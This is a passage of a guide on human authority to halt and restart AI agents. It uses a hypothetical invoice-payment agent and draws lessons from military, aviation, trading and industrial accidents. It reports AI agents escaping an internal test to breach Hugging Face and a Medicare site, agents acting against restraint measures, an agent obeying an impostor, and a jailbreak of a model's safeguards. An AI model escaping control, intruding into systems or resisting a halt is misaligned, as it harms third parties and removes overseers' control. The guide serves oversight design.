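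Someone also has to be reachable whenever the agent is running, because the first person to notice a problem may be outside the company. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A supplier who receives someone else's $40,000 at ten at night has no access to the invoice company's bank portal, so he needs a phone number that somebody answers. A small company that can't afford night cover could instead let the agent make payments only while someone is on duty.

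### A button that nobody pressed

The escalator that fatally trapped a man in Massachusetts in February 2026 had a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. According to Perez, two riders pulled at the man briefly and then moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Bystanders generally do more than this. In a study of security footage that Perez also cites, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two riders may not have noticed the button, or may not have realized they could stop the escalator.

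The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked, especially since people at the station may have remembered the death.

Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. A right to halt is similarly easy to miss if it appears only on page 14 of a company's AI policy. The invoice company should put the halt control on the supervisor's main screen and post the halt phone number on the wall.

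Whoever receives a halt request should also repeat it back at once, so that the person who made it knows it has reached someone. On current London trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a safer place. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. They couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An accounts clerk who reports a suspicious payment and hears nothing may also improvise, for example by asking the bank to cancel everything she can find.

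### The shootdown by USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 jets and nearly hit another. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

People on the ship chose to fire, and people had the authority to stop them. The case is therefore evidence about halt orders, but we can learn little from it about machines that act on their own.

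Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, the carrier and the ships that sail with it. But it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and it had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. The investigation, as Air Force Times and other outlets report it, gives this sequence:

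1. The carrier's jets took off at around 5 p.m. on 21 December. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ships and jets lost Link 16, the data network that connects them.
2. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern.
3. A new shift took over in the ship's combat information center. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was malfunctioning, but the new operators did not know this, as The Washington Times (2025) reports.
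4. People on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two more jets approached the carrier, the operators saw them as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.
5. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg fired a missile at each jet. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

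At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire. But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not order anyone to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The invoice agent would make about ten payments during a five-minute delay.

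A faster order would probably have come too late to save the first jet, because the missile launched at about the time of the first warning. It would have had a better chance of saving the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports a finding that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. Both launches were over within the first minute or so, so most of the five-minute delay did no damage, but during that time no order prevented the ship from firing at the third jet.

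The Navy's best chance to prevent the accident came before the launches. The investigation found that people across the strike group had enough information and time, but failed to provide "forceful backup". In the Navy this means challenging an apparent mistake, even a superior's, firmly enough to get a response. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little joint training and poor cohesion between the ships. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also criticised people throughout the chain of command for not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

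The sailors had trained to challenge mistakes, so they already had permission to speak up. The operators on the new shift also had less reason to doubt their screens, because nobody had told them that the identification equipment was failing. The invoice company could guard against that with a handover rule: "At each change of shift, the outgoing supervisor reads out every check that is not working, and the incoming supervisor repeats the list. While the check on suppliers' bank accounts is down, the agent must not make payments."

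The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. It found that the problem with identifying friendly aircraft also affected other types of ship. It also started 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. Officials gave reporters the number without describing each initiative, so outsiders can't judge whether any teaches officers to order a halt sooner.

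### Words that warn and words that order

The US military has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual that all the US services share, the word only notifies people of the danger. Someone still has to give an order, and the available orders have different effects:

| Words | Meaning | Missiles already in flight |
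|---|---|---|
| Bittersweet | We may be firing on friendly or neutral forces | No instruction |
| Cease fire | Stop firing, but keep tracking | Continue towards their targets |
| Cease engagement | Stop acting against a particular target | Continue towards their targets |
| Hold fire | Emergency order to stop firing on a particular target | Crew destroys them |

These definitions date from four months after the shootdown. If they already applied that night, an officer who ordered "cease fire" while the second missile was in the air would have left it on course, and "hold fire" would have been the order to destroy it. The two phrases sound interchangeable to an outsider. The manual also marks "hold fire" as having a different meaning in NATO, so an allied crew might not do what an American officer expects.

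"Stop the payments" is just as ambiguous. A clerk might block only unsent payments, while the person who gave the order assumes it also covers asking the bank to return money already sent. The tactical director of the Patriot battalion in Iraq gave an order that he meant only as preparation, and it caused a launch. The company needs one phrase for each action, and everyone who may use or hear a phrase should know what it means for money already sent.

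A halt order should tell people to block the account in the bank portal, rather than tell the agent to stop. Perez found two incidents in which an AI system resisted being stopped or corrected. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. An invoice agent may also misread an instruction, but it can't send money through a blocked account.

The company must also decide what happens if no further instruction follows a halt. British railway crews used to protect a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. The driver of a following train had to stop when his wheels set one off. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, he then had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The same default suits an invoice agent, whose payments should stay halted until someone says they may resume.

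### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

In most of the incidents Perez studied, nobody stopped the AI system, and his method affects how far that result applies to a company's own agent.

Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He developed his coding rules on 80 of its 1,480 incidents, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

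For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it. They agreed about 80% of the time on the first question but only about 60% on the second. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

A company, an infrastructure provider, a court or a government agency stopped the system in 209 of the 241 incidents in which it was halted. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in the other 32.

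Nobody stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. In 340 of these, or 35%, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to carry it out or the necessary technology did not exist. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the type of harm and system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but missing | Number | Share lacking authority | Share lacking technology |
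|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from information | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| AI agents, for any type of harm | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The agents are also counted in one of the rows above, according to the harm they did.

The last row is weak evidence that a company should worry more about the technology of stopping an agent than about who may use it, because Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents. Of the 30 agent incidents where technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six incidents are too few to tell us much about an agent that works through a bank portal, where a company can usually block payments.

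The overall figure of 80% also needs care because early stops rarely reach the database and because Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop".

The split between authority and technology is even less certain. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, under lack of legal authority, although he accepts that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. Classifying them as a technical problem would change the result considerably. He also chose 24 difficult or serious cases on which both models had agreed, rechecked them and corrected five.

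For a deployer, the 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop matter most, because they show that people with the means and authority to stop a system may still not do it. The incidents don't show why people failed to act, so a company can't use them to decide whether training, clearer duties or protection from blame would help most.

### When a person should not override

Making it easier to intervene can also cause harm if two sources give conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had automatic collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

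An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, but they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, followed their own system's command to descend, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

The controller couldn't see the collision-avoidance system's advice, and the Russian crew had only seconds to choose between two authoritative instructions. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. International procedures now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a controller knows a crew is following the system, he stops giving instructions that would change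 the aircraft's flight path.

It made sense to put the machine first here because the system had current information about both aircraft and could coordinate the two crews, while the controller had slower information and could not know what the system had advised. These reasons don't apply to every machine. For example, an invoice agent's confidence that a payment is correct should not outweigh a supplier's statement that the bank account isn't theirs.

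A similar conflict can arise when a person and an agent both fix the same mistake. Suppose the agent has underpaid a supplier by $500 and schedules a second payment for the difference. The supervisor also notices the error and sends $500 herself. Either correction would be right on its own, but together they overpay the supplier by $500. The doctrine could prevent this with the rule "Before correcting a payment, hold any correction that the agent has scheduled."

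The company should also decide in advance which instruction takes priority when two conflict. If the bank blocks a payment for suspected fraud, nobody should send the money another way, however certain the agent or a manager may be. If one member of staff says "halt" and another says "continue", payments should stay halted until someone with authority decides. That default usually works in an office because payments can wait. The crews over Überlingen could not pause, so they needed a rule that told them whether to climb or descend.

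### Protecting people who stop the work

In many dangerous industries, companies give workers "stop-work authority", a promise that anyone may stop a job that seems unsafe and that the company won't punish them for it.

Legal protection in the United States is narrower. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protects workers who refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The rule would not protect a supervisor who stopped a suspicious payment, so her employer would have to promise that protection itself.

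A stop-work policy is not always enough. Chevron had one when a pipe at its Richmond refinery began to leak in 2012, but staff looked for the source while the unit was still running. The pipe ruptured, and vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped. After the resulting fire, California adopted its rule on who may recommend or order a shutdown.

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who finds a fault pulls a cord that calls a team leader with a light and a sound. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, and it stops only if the two of them haven't fixed the problem by then. Workers pull the cord many times in a normal shift, usually without stopping the line. Because a pull causes little disruption, a worker doesn't have to be certain before asking for help. Holding one payment while a colleague checks it could work in much the same way.

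These examples do not prove that protection makes people speak up. Toyota changed the cost of stopping as well as the consequences for the worker, and Chevron's workers may have stayed silent for reasons other than fear. Still, if a company punishes people both for missing a fraud and for halting needlessly, a supervisor who has doubts has no safe choice.

The Navy won't publish the results of any disciplinary action over the Gettysburg shootdown. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said that discipline could range from making a sailor requalify for watch duty to proceedings under military law. Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted investigation does not say whether the Navy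 fired him for cause.

Some of the aircrew shared their own accounts of the shootdown, which later appeared on social media. The investigation found they were upset because they saw little accountability and no action to prevent another incident. Organizations should therefore protect individuals without keeping quiet about what happened. After each halt, the invoice company could tell staff what someone noticed, what she did and what the company changed, without naming her.

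The protection should cover needless halts as well as useful ones. London's transport rules make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Under that test in an office, the treasurer would be tempted to judge the supervisor's reason inadequate once the payments turned out to be fine. A safer test asks only whether the supervisor honestly believed that something might be wrong. The company should also keep the cost of a halt out of her department's budget, because a manager who has to pay the late fees will soon discourage halts, whatever the written policy says.

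### An authority clause for the invoice agent

The company could replace its one-line rule on halts with this:

> Anyone who works for the company may say "Hold the payment to [supplier]", and any member of the accounts staff who hears this must block the payment in the bank portal and repeat the words back. Any member of the accounts staff may say "Halt all payments" without giving a reason. She then blocks the agent's access in the bank portal and phones the duty officer, who repeats the words back. The supervisor on shift must do this within five minutes if a trigger for a full halt occurs. A duty officer answers the halt line, day or night, whenever the agent can make payments, and if nobody has signed on as duty officer, the agent may not pay. Neither order brings back money that has gone out; the order to ask the bank for its return is "Recall the payment to [supplier]". The supervisor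 may say "Resume the payment to [supplier]" once she has made the required check. Only the treasurer or the named deputy may say "Resume all payments", and payments stay halted until one of them does, whatever the agent reports and whoever else objects. Nobody may bypass a block that the bank has imposed for suspected fraud. The company will not discipline anyone, mark down her appraisal or charge her department for a hold or halt made in good faith, even if every payment was correct, but it may discipline someone who stops payments for a reason she knows to be false.

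"Hold" and "halt" sound alike over a bad phone line, so the person giving either order also names what to stop. If a clerk hears "Halt all payments" as "Hold all payments", the words "all payments" should still make the mistake clear when she repeats the order back.

The person who orders a full halt carries it out herself before she phones anyone, so the halt is already in force when the duty officer learns of it. This avoids a delay like the one in the Red Sea, where word of possible friendly fire spread for almost five minutes while the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. As under the earlier rule, the treasurer has to review the halt within an hour, so a mistaken halt should not delay suppliers for long.

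The duty officer doesn't have to be a payments expert. An outsider who reports a wrong payment at night mainly needs someone who can block payments and wake the treasurer. The company should therefore give the duty officer access to the bank portal and the same right to halt payments as the accounts staff.

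## Carrying out a halt and deciding when the agent may restart

At the invoice company, a supervisor who orders "Halt all payments" starts by blocking the agent's access in the bank portal. The agent can then send no more money, but the bank will still make the payments the agent had already scheduled for Friday, and the agent can still email suppliers to say that their money is on its way. Somebody also has to pay the electricity bill and decide when the agent may start again.

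### Three ways to stop a machine

An international standard for electrical machinery, IEC 60204-1, which Perez cites, distinguishes three categories of stop. Each has a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Category | The machine | The invoice agent | When it suits the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Loses access to the bank at once, even in the middle of a payment | Money may be going to the wrong place |
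| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Finishes the current invoice, updates the ledger, then loses access | The company is replacing the model |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Stops paying but keeps its access | The warehouse's records are down for an hour |

The choice depends on what happens when the power goes off. A robot arm may drop a heavy part in a category 0 stop, but its motors can keep holding the part in a category 2 stop. Cutting off the invoice agent mid-payment usually leaves only a ledger entry to correct, so the company can use category 0 whenever it suspects fraud.

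A category 1 stop relies on the agent to finish its work properly. Agents have sometimes acted against measures meant to restrain them, as OpenAI reported of its own models in August 2026, so a halt should not depend on an agent's cooperation. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that wiped its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut down because it was told to by an outsider who had copied the owner's display name. The agent did not check who he was.

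A category 2 stop is the easiest to reverse, including by accident, as happened with the Patriot launchers on standby in Iraq.

### What counts as a safe state

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order rather than all at once, because it may contain hot material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Perez describes several layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, and if that fails, sensors trigger valves that shut the process down automatically. Relief valves and physical barriers limit the damage if the shutdown fails too. In many plants, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown, so the shutdown doesn't depend on a stop command getting through.

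*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a similar default for agents. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it, so a payment would wait if the approval software crashed.

The shutdown system needs its own protection. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut down the plant. The invoice company should keep its block in the bank's portal, behind a login the agent has never had.

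Plant operators can define a safe state by temperature and pressure. The invoice company could say that its agent is in a safe state when all of these are true:

- The bank makes no payment unless a person has released it.
- Staff know which recent payments have gone out.
- No other agent or service is still acting on the agent's instructions.
- Someone can pay the bills that cannot wait.

The last condition is easy to forget, but if the company's insurance lapses on Thursday because nobody paid the premium, the halt has caused harm even though no wrong payment went out.

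### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had no procedures to guide its staff when its trading software failed on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

1. In late July, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
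2. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that switched on the new software elsewhere switched on the old code there.
3. The old code had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so it no longer stopped.
4. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
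5. The eighth server received customers' orders and began sending new orders of its own in rapid succession.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old code too.

A fault led Knight to make more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

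The attempted fix was a reasonable guess, because undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault and often works. But Knight tried it while the system was still connected to the market. If staff had disconnected it first, a wrong guess would have wasted time instead of causing more bad trades. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but going over it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

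### Controls that trading firms must keep

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, so Knight was already supposed to have better controls. The rule covers brokers with direct access to the market. They must:

- block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit
- block orders that are the wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates
- keep a written description of their controls and supervisory procedures
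- review how well the controls work at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that they comply

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under this rule. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the order also implies that firms should be able to halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

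The first two requirements take effect before an order leaves the firm, so they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A daily cap on the invoice agent's payments works the same way. The bank portal could also refuse any second payment with the same supplier, amount and invoice number, which would limit the damage from an agent that repeatedly paid the same 200 suppliers.

### The order of a halt

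A halt of the invoice agent has six steps, and a delay at each one causes a different problem.

| Step | At the invoice company | If this step is late |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new actions | Block the agent in the bank portal | Money keeps leaving while people investigate |
| Withdraw other credentials | Remove its access to email, the ledger and suppliers' files | It promises suppliers money that the bank will not send |
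| Deal with unfinished work | Cancel scheduled payments and stop anything else the agent started | Friday's payments go out on Friday |
| Preserve the logs | Copy them to a place the agent cannot reach | People destroy evidence as they clean up |
| Switch to a manual fallback | Staff pay urgent bills by hand | Essential services lapse |
| Tell those affected | Phone suppliers and anyone who received money by mistake | They make decisions on wrong information |

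The first step comes before any diagnosis because an agent can build on its own errors. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

The bank block also has to come before IT revokes the agent's other credentials. If IT removed the agent's access to the ledger first, the agent could keep making payments that the ledger didn't show. Staff paying bills by hand would then pay some suppliers twice.

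Unfinished work is hard to handle because it may be spread across several systems. The invoice agent might have assigned a second agent to chase missing delivery notes, and that agent might have its own login. Under Tallam's design, an agent can never have more authority than the agent that assigned its task. Withdrawing a permission from the first agent should therefore withdraw it from every agent further down the chain. Without this feature, staff have to find and stop each agent separately, so the company needs a list of what its agent can start.

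Staff should cancel anything about to go out, then copy the logs, and only then correct the ledger. If they corrected it first, they would overwrite the record of what the agent had done.

As soon as the block is in force, someone should ask the bank to recall any wrong payments, because a thief may move the money. Staff can wait to tell suppliers about the halt until the manual fallback is working. Otherwise, suppliers will phone to ask for money that nobody can send.

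Some actions cannot be reversed, even if people halt the agent quickly. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), discusses an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change, so stopping it would not have restored that customer's place.

### Hugging Face stopped the intrusion first

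When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff acted before they knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they closed the hole the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. When the company published this account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

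OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to realise what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

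Hugging Face had an easier decision than Knight because it lost nothing by shutting out an intruder, whereas Knight would have had to turn away customers' orders. But in both cases people could have stopped the damage without knowing its cause. The invoice supervisor can likewise block payments to a suspicious account before she knows whether a forger, the agent or a colleague entered the account number.

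Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which let it use AI to reconstruct events afterwards in hours rather than days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Any fallback needs the same preparation, so the invoice company should check before a halt whether its staff still have working bank logins.

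### Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using documents released in parliament:

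- On 19 June, the agent broke in.
- By 12 August, OpenAI had found and documented the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to its leaders. Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) that officials were furious about the delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

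A faster halt would not have fixed any of this, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. But the review that found the breach is worth copying. After any halt, the invoice company should search its past payments for the same fault, because the case somebody noticed may not have been the first.

The company should also phone a named person at each affected organisation and confirm that the message has arrived. It doesn't need to know the cause before it calls. "We may have sent your payment to the wrong account, and we are checking" is enough for a supplier to start looking for the money.

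### Four conditions for a restart

A supervisor can halt the agent on a suspicion, but restarting it should require evidence. If a halt uncovers a real fault, the agent should stay off until it meets four conditions.

**The company has found the cause of the fault, or can say which tasks it affects.** Suppose 14 wrong payments all came from scanned invoices, and nobody can explain why. If staff check 300 payments from electronic invoices and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such payments are wrong. That is enough evidence to restart small electronic payments while people handle the scanned ones, but not to restart $40,000 payments, which are worth holding even if only 1 in 257 is wrong.

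**Someone has tested the fix, including on cases that differ from the original.** Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm restricted that system and added a checklist item, but did not examine whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that only prevented that exact problem from recurring.

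OpenAI had a similar experience. After its agents caused an outage on an internal system on 4 July, OpenAI revoked the credentials involved and repaired the flaw the agents had used. Later that month the agents got out through a different flaw. So if a forged letter fools the invoice agent, the company should test the fix on letters forged in the names of several other suppliers.

If the agent got 1 invoice in 50 wrong before the fix, it needs about 150 correct results in a row to show that it has improved. It can be tested on old invoices without sending any money, so the test need not take long.

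**Someone other than the agent's owner signs off the restart.** The owner runs the agent day to day and is under the most pressure to restart it, because unpaid invoices build up during a halt. Three staff paying bills by hand, at five minutes each, can make 288 payments a day. That leaves 712 of the day's 1,000 invoices unpaid, and after a working week the backlog is more than 3,500. The treasurer, who already decides when payments resume, can also sign off the restart, provided that she doesn't run the agent herself.

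The test results should be attached to whatever she signs. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to say the firm's controls complied with the market access rule. He didn't notice that it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. After the failure, the SEC made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its plans for responding to incidents. Such a review would be excessive after most halts at an invoice company, but not after a failure that nearly bankrupted it.

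The agent should restart in stages, beginning with work that is easy to check and correct, under a low daily limit. If it makes bad payments again, staff can then stop it after a few rather than a few hundred.

### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the restart that followed is a real case to compare with these conditions. Most details come from Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an interest in presenting its safeguards well. Perez notes that Anthropic contested the government's order.

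The cause was known from the start. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones could do the same. It concluded that the problem was minor, but still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. A US government testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards, and the decision to lift the restrictions was the government's, not Anthropic's.

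| Date | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | A set of US organisations, with government approval, for Mythos 5 only |
| 1 July | Users worldwide, for Fable 5 on Anthropic's own products |
| Later | Customers who use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |

The process met the first three conditions fairly well, but its stages are less convincing as a safety measure. Although Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned to a small group first, Fable 5 went from no users to worldwide release in a day. The later date for cloud customers seems to have been for logistical reasons. An invoice company that restarted its agent this way would let it pay all its suppliers on the first morning.

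The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding, and passes them to an older model. A deployer whose agent ran on Fable 5 therefore got back a model that behaved differently from the one it had tested. The deployer should have applied its own restart conditions before restarting the agent, even though the provider had declared the model ready.

### A checklist for the invoice agent

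The company could put the whole procedure on one page. To halt all payments:

1. At once, block the agent in the bank portal and phone the duty officer. Ask the bank to recall any payment that looks wrong.
2. Within 15 minutes, withdraw every other login on the agent's list.
3. Within 30 minutes, cancel the payments it has scheduled and stop every agent or service it has started.
4. Within an hour, copy the agent's logs, the bank's records and the ledger to a folder the agent has never been able to open. Correct nothing until this is done.
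5. The same day, mark each recent payment as sent, unsent or unknown. Pay urgent bills by hand, but only after the bank confirms that they are unsent.
6. By the end of the day, phone everyone who received money by mistake or is missing money, whether or not the cause is known.

To restart:

1. If the treasurer's review finds no fault, she may resume payments at once. She must check the original worry against a source other than the agent, and staff must first account for every payment marked "unknown".
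2. If there was a fault, write down its cause or its limits, and search the past three months of payments for earlier cases.
3. Test the fix on old invoices with known answers and on new variations of the fault.
4. The treasurer signs with the results attached. The agent's owner may not sign.
5. Delete the payments that the agent prepared before the halt, and have it prepare them again.
6. A person releases the first 150 payments. For the next week, the agent may pay only long-standing suppliers, up to $50,000 a day. After that the normal rules apply, and changed bank accounts need approval until the agent has completed a new run of 770 correct payments.
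7. If the same fault appears again at any stage, halt all payments and go back to step 2.

The times and amounts are starting points that the company should adjust to its own staff and payments. The first restart rule matters most for everyday use, because staff would soon become reluctant to halt the agent if every false alarm meant a week of tests and limits.

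## Training supervisors, testing them and revising the doctrine

The invoice company now has triggers, an authority clause and a checklist for halting its agent. Its supervisor has read all three, but reading them is poor preparation for a real halt. On a normal day she reviews about 21 flagged payments and finds nothing wrong with 20 of them. Months may pass before she has to halt all payments, and by then she may not recognise the trigger or remember the steps.

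### Why rehearsing the steps is not enough

The company should rehearse the checklist, because blocking the agent in the bank portal takes the same clicks whatever has gone wrong. But in an announced drill, the supervisor already knows there is a problem, whereas in a real case she has to work that out from evidence that may be incomplete or false.

The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why drills suit some tasks and not others. Soldiers set up equipment in a fixed order, so an instructor can time and check each step. In an air battle, several sequences of decisions may lead to a good result, and the crew has to choose between them as the situation changes. A trainee could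 meet the standard for every separate task without understanding the battle.

Skill at drills can also give crews false confidence. Hawley and colleagues use Klein and Pierce's term "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who think they are ready for combat because they have mastered the routines.

Adding surprises to the drills helps, but Hawley and colleagues don't think it is enough. Trainees may learn each surprise as another routine, rather than as an example of the many things that can go wrong. They also recognise a scenario after about three uses and start trying to beat it. If the invoice company shows its supervisor the same forged letter every quarter, she will learn to spot that letter but may not get better at spotting other forgeries.

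### What the Army's researchers recommended

Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to practise hard cases under an expert who watches closely, explains why each decision was right or wrong, and lets them try again. In much of the unit training they observed, crews ran through scenarios without that supervision or feedback.

They also wanted crews to learn how reliable the system is, why it fails and when it is more likely to fail. A crew could then trust it in some situations and check it closely in others. A similar briefing for the invoice supervisor might read: "The agent reads electronic invoices almost perfectly. On scanned invoices it sometimes confuses 3 and 8. It cannot tell a forged letterhead from a real one." She would know to check the digits on a scan. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared crews could adjust their trust this finely.

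Their other concern was time. They compared how long people trained and worked under supervision before they qualified for a full operational role:

| Role | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller at a regional centre | 28 to 40 months |

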